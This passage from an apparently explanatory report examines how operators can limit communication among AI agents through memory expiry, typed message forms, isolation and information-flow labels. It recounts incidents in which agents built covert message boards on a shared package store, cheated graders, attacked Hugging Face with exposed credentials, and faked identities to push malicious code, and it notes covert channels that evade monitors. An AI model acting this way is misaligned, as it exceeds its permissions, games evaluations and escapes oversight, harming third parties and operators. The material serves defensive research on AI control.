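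The alternative is to give every copy the creation date of the oldest entry it came from. No version in the store can then outlast the original's deadline, however often agents rewrite it. The content can still spread widely before then. At 0.2 copies per entry per day and a 28-day limit, one entry could become about 270 by the last day if there were enough readers.

Deleting only the original memory does much less than also deleting what was derived from it. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in conversations and then made the original messages unreadable. An attacker with access to the storage could still recover 67 of the secrets from memories the model had derived from those messages. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents learned new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful original procedures recovered little of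 the lost performance. Also removing the procedures learned from them recovered more, though not all.

The difficulty is deciding which entries count as descendants. Margalit and colleagues correctly traced all 50 of their four-step chains of entries back to the start, but their test program had recorded each entry's parent, whereas an agent might not report which notes influenced it. Ameur and colleagues instead count everything in the model's context when it wrote an entry as a parent of that entry. The key needed to decrypt an entry depends on the keys of all its parents, so destroying one original key makes every descendant unreadable without anyone having to find the descendants. The attacker recovered none of the secrets with this system.

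If a new note inherits the age of the oldest note in the agent's context, useful notes expire early. When an agent has 20 notes in view, with ages spread evenly over a 28-day lifetime, the oldest is about 26.7 days old on average, so anything the agent writes will last only about 1.3 days. With three notes in view, it will last about 7 days. Ameur and colleagues found the same problem with deletion. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model wrote from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four turns at a time. An operator who wants copies to inherit the age of their sources should therefore have agents write memories from small amounts of text.

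Even this rule covers only the text that the software tracks. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, agents wrote the goal into ordinary files, and the goal still got through in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and task with the tool available. An agent in a long session can also keep expired content in its context and write it down again later. Agents may also reinvent a habit after every trace of it is gone.

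### What forgetting costs

In GitHub's trials with developers, 90% of the Copilot coding agent's proposed changes were good enough to merge when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Expiry should lower that share by less than 7 points, because the agent keeps recent entries. Dividing memory also makes agents repeat work. Rezazadeh and colleagues found that sharing memory among five users cut calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with isolated memories, while accuracy stayed similar or improved slightly.

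Agents may also repeat mistakes. Suppose every team regularly runs into the same fault and needs an hour to work out the cause. The organization spends that hour once if it has one permanent store, but about 52 hours a year if it has four separate stores that delete entries after 28 days. Expiry is especially bad for rare problems, since a lesson about a fault that occurs once a year will be deleted before anyone needs it. A reviewer could move such lessons into the permanent read-only store, but then the reviewer's mistakes would also be permanent.

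Shorter memory doesn't necessarily make a team less uniform. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming games, agents that remembered fewer interactions ended up with fewer competing conventions.

Expiry could also destroy evidence. If entries last 5 days and someone discovers an incident on day 20, investigators cannot see what the agents had read. The operator can avoid this by deleting entries from the agents' memory while keeping a separate log for people. Anthropic's stores save a version of every change and keep it for 30 days, even if an agent deletes the memory. Operators can export the history to keep it longer. The record of each session also shows which files the agent read, which helps investigators trace how a habit spread. No working agent should be able to read the separate log. Expired content can still return to the team if an AI monitor reads the log and then writes advice into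 the team's notes.

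## Can messages be held to fixed forms and small sizes?

An operator can have agents exchange short forms instead of prose, and can limit how much they send. Forms leave little room for arguments or instructions, and large models can usually fill them in correctly. But a determined sender can spell out a long instruction over many small messages, and a single free-text field restores most of the capacity that a form removes.

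### A form in place of a message

A typed schema defines which fields a message must have and which values each field may take. An agent on the compiler team reporting in free text might write that task 41 failed with 87% of tests passing, and add that the quick test suite checks only a tenth of the files, so fixing those is enough. Under the schema below, the agent can send only "41, failed, 87", so it can't pass on the tip about the quick suite.

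| Field | Allowed values | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task number | Whole number from 1 to 64 | 6 bits |
| Status | Started, passed, failed, blocked | 2 bits |
| Tests passed | Whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits |

The receiving software checks each message before any agent sees it. It rejects a message with a missing or extra field, a task number of 99, a status of "failed, but see my notes" or a result of "most of them". But it accepts "41, passed, 100" even if the task failed, because a schema checks only the form of a message. Having software fill in the result from the test log is safer. Chu and Shen (2026) used a similar design in some of the experiments in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, where agents chose which facts to send and software copied in the values.

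*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) traces typed messages to KQML and FIPA-ACL, two standards from the 1990s and 2000s that labelled messages between programs by purpose, such as informing, requesting or proposing. MetaGPT, a 2023 system that gave language models roles in a software company, had them exchange structured documents such as requirements and designs. Those documents still contained a lot of prose, so they organized the work but did little to limit what agents could tell each other.

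### How much a message can carry

A field with *n* allowed values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 16 options carries at most 4 bits. The whole form above carries fewer than 15 bits. A free-text message of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits. Ordinary prose carries much less because many of its words are predictable.

Small messages slow a transfer but don't prevent it. At 4 bits a message, a 400-bit instruction needs 100 messages, which takes ten days if the operator allows ten messages a day. The two agents also need a shared code, and the receiver has to keep the pieces until the last one arrives. If the receiver's notes expire after five days, it never has more than half of the instruction, unless it copies the pieces into new notes. Most of the habits discussed so far spread without this kind of deliberate effort.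 An agent that merely notices a useful trick is unlikely to encode it in a series of test results.

Copies of one model may need far fewer bits, because a short cue can evoke a long pattern that both already have. If sender and receiver share 1,000 known patterns of behaviour, picking one takes about 10 bits, however long its full description would be. Patterns the receiver already expects can take even fewer. Under an ideal code, a message takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the receiver gave that pattern beforehand, so a shortcut it expected with probability one half takes one bit. Size limits are therefore less effective against tendencies that all the copies share than against ideas that are new to the receiver.

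A limit on tokens also only loosely limits information. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another agent knew which entry the team needed. Agents could deliver at most 64 tokens. When software sent as many labelled entries as would fit, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the second agent first requested the entry it needed, the team answered all 100 correctly, because a request for one of 64 entries takes only 6 bits and the reply takes 1. Packing four entries into each character also made the whole table fit, and the team then answered all 50 sampled questions correctly without the second agent having to request an entry.

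### What forms and caps do to performance

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) compares typed forms with free text. Each of 25 agents had an encrypted message that only one other agent could decode. The agents had to pass the messages along a fixed network and return the decoded text, using either forms or free text. Seven of the 11 open-weight models did better on average with free text, and four did better with forms. In a ring network, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents recovered 69% of their messages with forms and 99% with free text, while Gemma4-31B agents recovered 89% with forms and 77% with free text.

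Forms didn't consistently reduce traffic either. In a chain, GLM-5.2 agents sent about 1,250 messages with forms, 45% of them duplicates, and about 570 with free text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents did the opposite, sending about 580 with forms and 1,140 with free text. There were only three runs per setting, so small differences mean little. The clearest advantage of forms was that software could classify errors, such as a message sent in the wrong direction.

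Some models can't reliably fill in forms. In *Less Is More* (2026), models had to turn questions about program code into typed requests. The large models always produced valid requests, but small ones failed in 35–47% of attempts. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared structured tool requests with plain-language ones. Two models scored 0% with the structured format, while GPT-5 did almost equally well with either. The plain-language format also used 25% fewer tokens, so structure by itself doesn't make messages shorter.

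Prakash's results suggest that the token savings come from leaving out prose. Replacing text with short typed fields cut tokens by 37% with no observed loss of quality, while wrapping the same prose in a structured format cut them by only 7%. The test used three small models and 20 tasks per format, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of quality. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that improved accuracy and used fewer tokens by replacing prose plans with typed pseudocode.

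Raising a cap on message length helps only if the receiver can use what arrives. In a larger, 1,024-entry version of Chu and Shen's table test, the packed table fit into 256 tokens, but the agents answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When the receiver first asked for the entry it needed, 64 tokens were enough to answer all 25. The packed table did as well only when the researchers let the receiver reason for longer.

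The effect of cutting messages may also depend on who sends them. Park, Jeong and colleagues (*TeamGym*, 2026) gave agents different facts from documents such as contracts and company filings. The team had to combine these facts to reach a decision. On average, teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that had all the facts. But on one set of tax problems, decisions improved when agents that held none of the needed facts sent no messages.

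Shorter messages also let a hub read messages from more agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the hub's context as a limit on that number. With room for 32,000 tokens, a hub can read 16 messages of 2,000 tokens or 160 messages of 200. Merging overlapping messages also shortens what agents read. In *MOC*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model. In teams of 20 agents, it cut the input by about 9% compared with passing on everything their method collected.

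The choice of fields can matter more than the size of the form. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent knew which of two connectors a customer had ordered, and another knew which one had arrived. Each agent alone saw a 50% chance of a match, so exchanging probabilities gave them no new information. One bit identifying the connector would have settled the question. Across 60 cases that also involved other specifications, the team was right 44 times when it combined probabilities and all 60 times when it received the specifications. Probabilities were enough in another task, where agents combined independent sensor readings. An operator therefore has to know in advance what the receiver will need, which is easier for routine work than for open-ended problems.

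### Do forms make agents less persuasive?

Forms that omit reasoning seem to make wrong answers less persuasive. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions, then separated the answer in each message from its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only a disagreeing teammate's answer multiplied the odds that the agent chose that answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence for Qwen3.5-9B and 60% for Gemma-4-E4B. A form that allows only answers would therefore remove much, but not all, of the influence.

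In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an effect in the same direction in three other models. They told an agent that its previous answer was correct, then showed it a teammate's wrong answer, either alone or with plausible reasoning written for the question.

| Model | Adopted a bare wrong answer | Adopted it with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 87.0% |
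| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0% | 37.2% |

The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary work. In a broader test with five GPT-4o agents, exchanging only answers used 36% fewer tokens than exchanging full reasoning, and the majority answer was correct almost as often (77.2% versus 77.4%). But agents that only reconsidered their own answers also reached 77.4%, so restricting messages was unlikely to reduce accuracy much in this test.

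Capping the number of rounds may preserve some independence, but one round is often enough to change an agent's answer. Batra and colleagues found that after twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent agents, compared with 1.70–2.10 for three that reconsidered alone. When they had Qwen agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, 65% of the answers that would change during debate had already changed.

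Fields describing the sender can also be persuasive. In Batra and colleagues' tests, a teammate's stated track record (strong or poor) influenced agents more than its stated status (professor or ordinary member of the public). Prakash found that unreliable confidence ratings made combined answers worse than having no ratings. Any reliability score in a form should come from checked results, not from the sender.

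These experiments measured how answers spread, and habits may spread differently. A fixed message format would not have stopped the cheat from spreading in Vaid's experiments, because teammates could read the code itself. The label marking the code as accepted or rejected carried only one bit, yet it influenced how many agents copied the cheat.

### Free-text fields and attachments

Many practical schemas contain fields that accept almost anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample message format with eight permitted types, such as "request" and "propose". The type carries 3 bits, but the format also has a field for natural-language content and another for arbitrary extra data. If an operator adds a 200-token comment field to the 15-bit form above, the comment accounts for more than 99% of the total capacity. Number fields can also carry many bits. A 15-digit result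 carries about 50, compared with 6.7 for a whole-number percentage.

Attachments are harder to restrict, because agents that write software together have to exchange code, and code can contain comments and tricks. If a message in a strict form includes a link to a shared file, the receiver can read everything in that file.

An operator also needs to decide what happens when a message fails the check. Prakash's protocol falls back to simpler formats and eventually to plain text, so that communication never stops. This fallback wouldn't work as a safety measure, because an agent could regain free text by sending invalid forms. The software should return an error instead. Some messages need prose, especially objections that the form's designer didn't foresee. Agents can send those to a reviewer outside the team through the protected channel described earlier, while messages between teammates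 stay on the form.

Limits on length can also make free text harder to understand. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), models developed compact shared symbols under a process that selected for correct answers per token. A team of agents might similarly develop abbreviations that people can't easily read. Models can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads every comment may still miss it.

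### Exchanging activations instead of text

Some researchers are doing the opposite and letting agents exchange activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One common method passes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token at every layer. If both agents run on the same model, the receiver can continue as though it had processed the sender's context itself. This can save the computation needed to write and read a message.

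Sending hidden states instead of tokens also greatly increases capacity. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of such methods, estimates that one token can carry at most about 15–17 bits, while one hidden state (the numbers for one token at one layer) has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. Sending 40,000 bits would take 10,000 messages of 4 bits each. Raw capacity overstates how much useful information the numbers hold, but no schema with a few allowed values could contain such a channel.

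Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what agents gain from a relayed cache. When only the sender knew a fact needed for a four-option question, Qwen3-8B agents answered 100% of questions correctly with the right cache and 23–25% with a cache that lacked the fact, so caches can carry private information. But on standard tests that the receiver could solve alone, a cache from a different question worked about as well as the right one. In one medical test, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Better scores with caches therefore don't by themselves show that agents are sharing useful information.

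*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that bystanders can follow what participants tell each other in a shared human language, but cannot directly read the caches that agents exchange. Liu suggests using activations for intermediate signals between agents and natural language wherever people need oversight. However, to prevent organization-wide dispositions, an operator needs to read those intermediate messages.

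Agents that can use their models only through a text interface can't set up activation exchange themselves, so an operator can rule it out when building the system. Doing so may reduce accuracy only slightly at present. LatentMAS, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues examined, had a reported average gain of 2.8% over a text version across nine tests. Savings in time and computing may give operators a stronger reason than accuracy to adopt activation exchange.

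## Can agents coordinate without sending messages?

Agents that can't message each other can still coordinate by changing things they share. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The case shows that limits on messages achieve little when agents share a place to write. These agents were never completely isolated, so the case doesn't show what complete isolation would achieve.

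### Traces that inform and instruct

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, credits the idea to Pierre-Paul Grassé, who used it in 1959 to explain how termites build nests without a plan. A termite drops scented material, the scent attracts other termites to drop more in the same place, and a structure grows.

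*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) distinguishes traces that are part of the work, such as a half-built column that prompts further building, from separate markers, such as an ant's scent trail. Agents that write software leave both kinds of trace. An unfinished function is part of the work, while the small files that Carlini's agents used to claim tasks are markers.

A trace can carry both information and an instruction, even if the agent that left it intended neither. A claim file shows that an agent is working on a task, so other agents should pick a different one. A commit (a saved change to the code) that renames a function shows what has changed, and agents whose code uses the function have to adapt. An entry in a work queue records an unfinished job and serves as an instruction to whichever agent takes it next. A seller that posts a higher price on a public board informs its rivals and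 may be inviting them to match it.

### Experiments without messages

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would coordinate without being told that other agents existed. In each run, four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could list, read and write named entries. The instructions described the store as a place to keep intermediate results.

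Two of the four tasks were halves of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, its partner had to add up the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number. Each saved its own sum in the store under the symbol the task used for it. When each looked at the store again, it found an entry under the symbol for the missing sum and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

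| Model | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both partners were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

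The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. When another agent's entry was visible, agents almost always read it.

The researchers then gave each agent a private store that looked the same. Both partners had been right in 49 of 50 runs, and this fell to none. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, it fell from 47 of 50 to none. Complete separation therefore prevented coordination, at least for agents with no other channel between them.

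Removing one clause from the instructions had nearly as large an effect on whether agents read each other's entries. The original instructions ended by telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50. They still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partners had written to it. An operator could easily add such a clause to make agents more careful, without realizing that it opens a channel between them.

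These results don't show that the agents meant to communicate. Entries didn't name their author, so an agent could have mistaken its partner's result for something the workspace provided. The tasks also supplied matching names for the entries, which made the right entry easy to recognize. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and instructions, both GPT-6 Astra partners were right in only 13 of 50 runs. Outside an experiment, agents would have to think of matching names themselves. Copies of one model sometimes do, and 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents gave their branches the same name.

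Agents that never run at the same time can also coordinate through traces. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which agents in a simulated world copied and improved devices that earlier agents had left behind.

On some tasks, agents coordinate better by editing shared work than by talking. Rodriguez had agents schedule meetings by editing a shared timetable. The software showed them where the problems were, such as double bookings, and applied only changes that improved the timetable. This method solved 48.5% of 270 cases, compared with 11.1% when agents held a conversation and 1.5% when a manager directed them. The automatic check may account for part of the advantage, and timetables suit the method because fixing one time slot rarely disrupts a distant one. Still, when the shared work shows what needs doing, cutting messages may reduce performance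 only slightly and do little to prevent coordination.

### A software store becomes a message board

The July 2026 incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated computing environment (a sandbox) that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store it ran internally. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that this store doesn't isolate its users' activity, so agents could see traces of what others had downloaded.

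Agents had already used the store to communicate during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent that was missing a file reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On June 27, security staff linked an alert to an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. By then agents had also taken control of the store, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

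Agents had set up new boards by the end of the next day. The most popular one began when an agent concluded its task was impossible, noticed others were using the same store, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist.

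The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the grader would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting those answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Being able to communicate didn't correct the mistake, probably because they had all taken it from the same paper.

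The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because agents hoped data stored there would reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found publicly exposed login details and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent confirmed it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents eventually gained access to production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

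The attack faded after many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same time on July 12. The investigators think an outside process ended them, but don't know which. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the attack the next day.

### How the group organized itself

Nobody gave these agents a leader. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the part in brackets is redacted), and the founder sent it a file of notes. Instead of doing everything itself, the new agent began assigning work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

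PHASEONE[big] had no authority over the others, though training to work in teams may have made them more likely to follow it. Other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, so removing this one hub might not have stopped the group from organizing.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could veto a plan, declare itself the owner of a file, or ask others to hold off. In one team, only the owner was supposed to replace a certain file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none did.

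Personal mailboxes show how a convention can arise through both independent invention and copying. An agent created the first known mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main message list had become too long. Others then copied the practice, and the investigators counted over 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by July 13.

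Some agents ran experiments that could help the others but were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and sometimes pressured reluctant ones to keep their promises. METR concludes that the group using the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work.

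### Why agents said they joined

The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons, and the table shows the main ones.

| Reason | Agents, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
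| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents seem to have joined because they had the same problem and thought the attack might help solve it. Fewer cited an assignment or a wish to help. But agents elsewhere on the board often shared discoveries that didn't benefit their own tasks, so willingness to help may have mattered more than the table suggests. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

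Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics. For example, one agent vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, which it saw as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed it accepted the veto.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, others saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. An official channel for objections might have helped the agents that couldn't find one, but not those that never thought of objecting.

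### What the investigators could and couldn't check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received most of the relevant records. They sampled 100 messages and matched 99 to agents in their transcripts. They also found that agents had communicated in other places, within the package store and on outside services, though probably much less than on the main board.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or what agents did inside OpenAI's network after July 13. The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's explanation that unauthorized communication grew out of training for teamwork therefore rests on its own analysis.

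The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered most of the remaining 5%. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions agents falsified, although every known case was a small test. The size of the message board is therefore better established than the agents' motives.

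### Messages left in public

Agents can also coordinate through websites that their operator doesn't control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in late July 2026 while testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes one agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left accounts and other materials, with instructions for using them, which later agents found and used.

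AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also tried to get malicious code into a public project, and created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person caught the code and rejected it.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and hadn't specifically told them not to use it in this way. None of them escaped from a sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI says it can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

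### Did isolation fail, or was it missing?

One could conclude from these incidents that restricting communication is hopeless, because useful agents need tools, tools leave traces, and capable agents notice those traces. OpenAI's agents built a message board during training, lost it when the company rebuilt the store, and built another within about a day of the tests restarting. They also found several alternatives to the main board, so closing one channel may only lead agents to use another.

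But OpenAI had never fully isolated its agents. It gave them no way to message each other, but it connected them to a store they could all read and write to. According to METR, the permissions that agents needed to install packages also let them post on the July board. AISI's agents shared even more because they had internet access. Neither incident shows what happens when agents have no shared place to write. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, removing the shared store reduced joint success to zero.

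The agents were able to start the boards because they weren't isolated from each other, but complete isolation would work only if a determined agent couldn't break it. In May, agents shared notes that helped them gain internet access two weeks later, so separating them early might have prevented the break-out. In July, however, an agent reached the internet about 16 hours before the first known message on a new board, according to OpenAI's timeline, so removing the board wouldn't have prevented that access.

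The agents on the board were also not a random sample. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Many agents discovered the board while looking for a way to cheat on a task they couldn't do. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part.

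Cutting the connection would not have removed this motive. Each agent could still have looked for its own way to cheat, and some would probably have found one. The board let agents pool their discoveries and labour, and it let hundreds of them move quickly to the same target once one had shown that the attack worked. Isolation would have helped most against these effects.

Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for stopping when they get stuck, would address the motive more directly. In later tests, OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and this reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Those tests were preliminary, but they suggest that operators shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

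### What counts as a shared surface

To know whether agents are isolated, an operator has to account for everything that one agent can change and another can notice. Some of these shared surfaces are obvious, such as files, code repositories and memory stores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists task queues and comments attached to other agents' work.

The count also has to include services that support the work, such as package stores, caches (temporary copies of downloaded material), test servers and logs. A service may count even if access to it is labelled "read-only", because a download can leave a record that other agents see. Names, labels and timestamps can carry messages, just as file contents can. A shared machine can also carry messages if one agent can slow it down and another can measure the delay.

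Agents can also coordinate through surfaces outside the organization if they can reach them. These include public code repositories, discussion pages, file-sharing services and any account whose login details an agent has left behind. An operator can inspect its own package store, but if agents have open internet access, it can't list every page where one might leave a note.

Agents can share a surface without running at the same time. A note left during a test on Monday can reach an agent that starts on Friday, so the operator's communication graph needs to include earlier and later runs, as well as agents working on unrelated projects. OpenAI's agents had different tasks, and many belonged to separate batches, so a separate graph for each team would have missed most of the links between them.

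For each surface, the operator should record who can change it and who can notice the change. A surface that *w* of *n* agents can change and all *n* can see creates *w*(*n* − 1) one-way links. With 16 agents, that is 240 links if all can write and 15 if only one can. The totals for different surfaces can't just be added together, because many of the links connect the same agents. If 16 agents share five surfaces that all can read and write, closing four of them leaves all 240 links in place.

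## How can the limits be enforced?

An operator can enforce limits with software that runs outside the agents and blocks forbidden connections or transfers. Network segmentation controls which systems an agent can reach, and information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go. Security engineers developed both to contain intruders and prevent leaks. They are less effective at stopping a habit from spreading among agents that are allowed to share their work, because nothing marks the habit as forbidden.

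### Instructions and enforced limits

The simplest way to limit communication is to tell agents what not to do, such as contacting other teams or passing on private data. This works only if each agent follows the instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models summarizing meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit privacy instructions. The models in that test are now old, but most of Vaid's much newer agents also copied an accepted cheat despite instructions not to bypass the tests.

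Software outside the agents can enforce limits without their cooperation. If the network has no route from agent 3 to agent 12, agent 3 can't send a message there, even if it thinks it has a good reason to. But software can only check measurable properties of a message, such as its sender, destination, size and origin, so operators still need to give agents instructions on vaguer matters, such as not recommending doubtful shortcuts.

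The agents must also be unable to change the software that enforces the limits. OpenAI's agents had taken control of their shared package store by early July 2026, so any limits the store enforced would have been unreliable.

### Zones and a gateway

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the connections between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends small zones that each protect a few resources, instead of one guarded boundary around the whole network. Under zero trust, no connection is trusted just because it comes from inside the network. Operators assume that an intruder has already got in, and they try to limit how far the intruder can go by refusing every connection they haven't explicitly allowed.

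Suppose each of the four groups with linked leads becomes a zone. The operator's list then allows 60 of the 240 one-way connections between the 16 agents, and the network refuses the other 180. All messages pass through a gateway, which is ordinary software and could work as follows:

1. It checks the sender's identity, using a credential that no other agent has.
2. It looks up whether this sender may contact this destination.
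3. It checks whether the sender has exceeded its limit, such as 20 messages an hour.
4. It delivers or refuses the message, and records the decision in a log that the agents can't read or change.

CISA also recommends checking throughout a connection that access is still necessary and authorized. For agents, this could mean closing a link as soon as the task that needed it is finished.

The first check fails if agents share a login, as OpenAI's did. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends giving each agent its own identity and clearly separating agents and functions, according to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*. The Australian agency has also advised organizations that use agents for cyber defence to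 isolate them and strictly control how systems interact, GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports. This is general security advice, so it doesn't cover how much separation would prevent shared habits.

Shared services are the main difficulty. CISA tells organizations to identify what each resource depends on before they write the rules. Agents in every zone may depend on the same package store, test server and memory store, so the operator has to allow connections to all three. If agents can leave traces in these services, the connections link the zones again. The operator could give each zone its own copy of the services, but would then have to run four copies of each.

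A gateway also can't ensure that permitted connections carry only permitted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, which an attacker can manipulate into sending sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. To prevent this, the software has to track where the data in the email came from.

### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label whenever the data moves. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the general theory. Most access controls at the time checked only whether a program could open a file, not where the contents could go afterwards.

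In Denning's model, *A* → *B* means that data labelled *A* may flow to a place labelled *B*. The combined label of two pieces of data is *A* ⊕ *B*. If a program computes a result from data labelled *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, it may store the result in a place labelled *B* only if

*A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*

The labels form a lattice, which means any two labels have a lowest label at or above both and a highest label at or below both. Data may flow only to an equal or higher label, and combined data takes the lowest label at or above the labels of all its parts. The labels can be military levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, where combining confidential and secret data gives secret data. Labels can also be sets. A report that draws on medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial} and may go only to places cleared for both.

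In a lattice, if data may flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, it must also be allowed to flow from *A* to *C*. Otherwise, a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. The same problem arises when an operator blocks messages from agent 1 to agent 12 but lets both exchange messages with a hub. The gateway permits both connections, so agent 1's data can still reach agent 12. A label would stay with the data when the hub passes it on.

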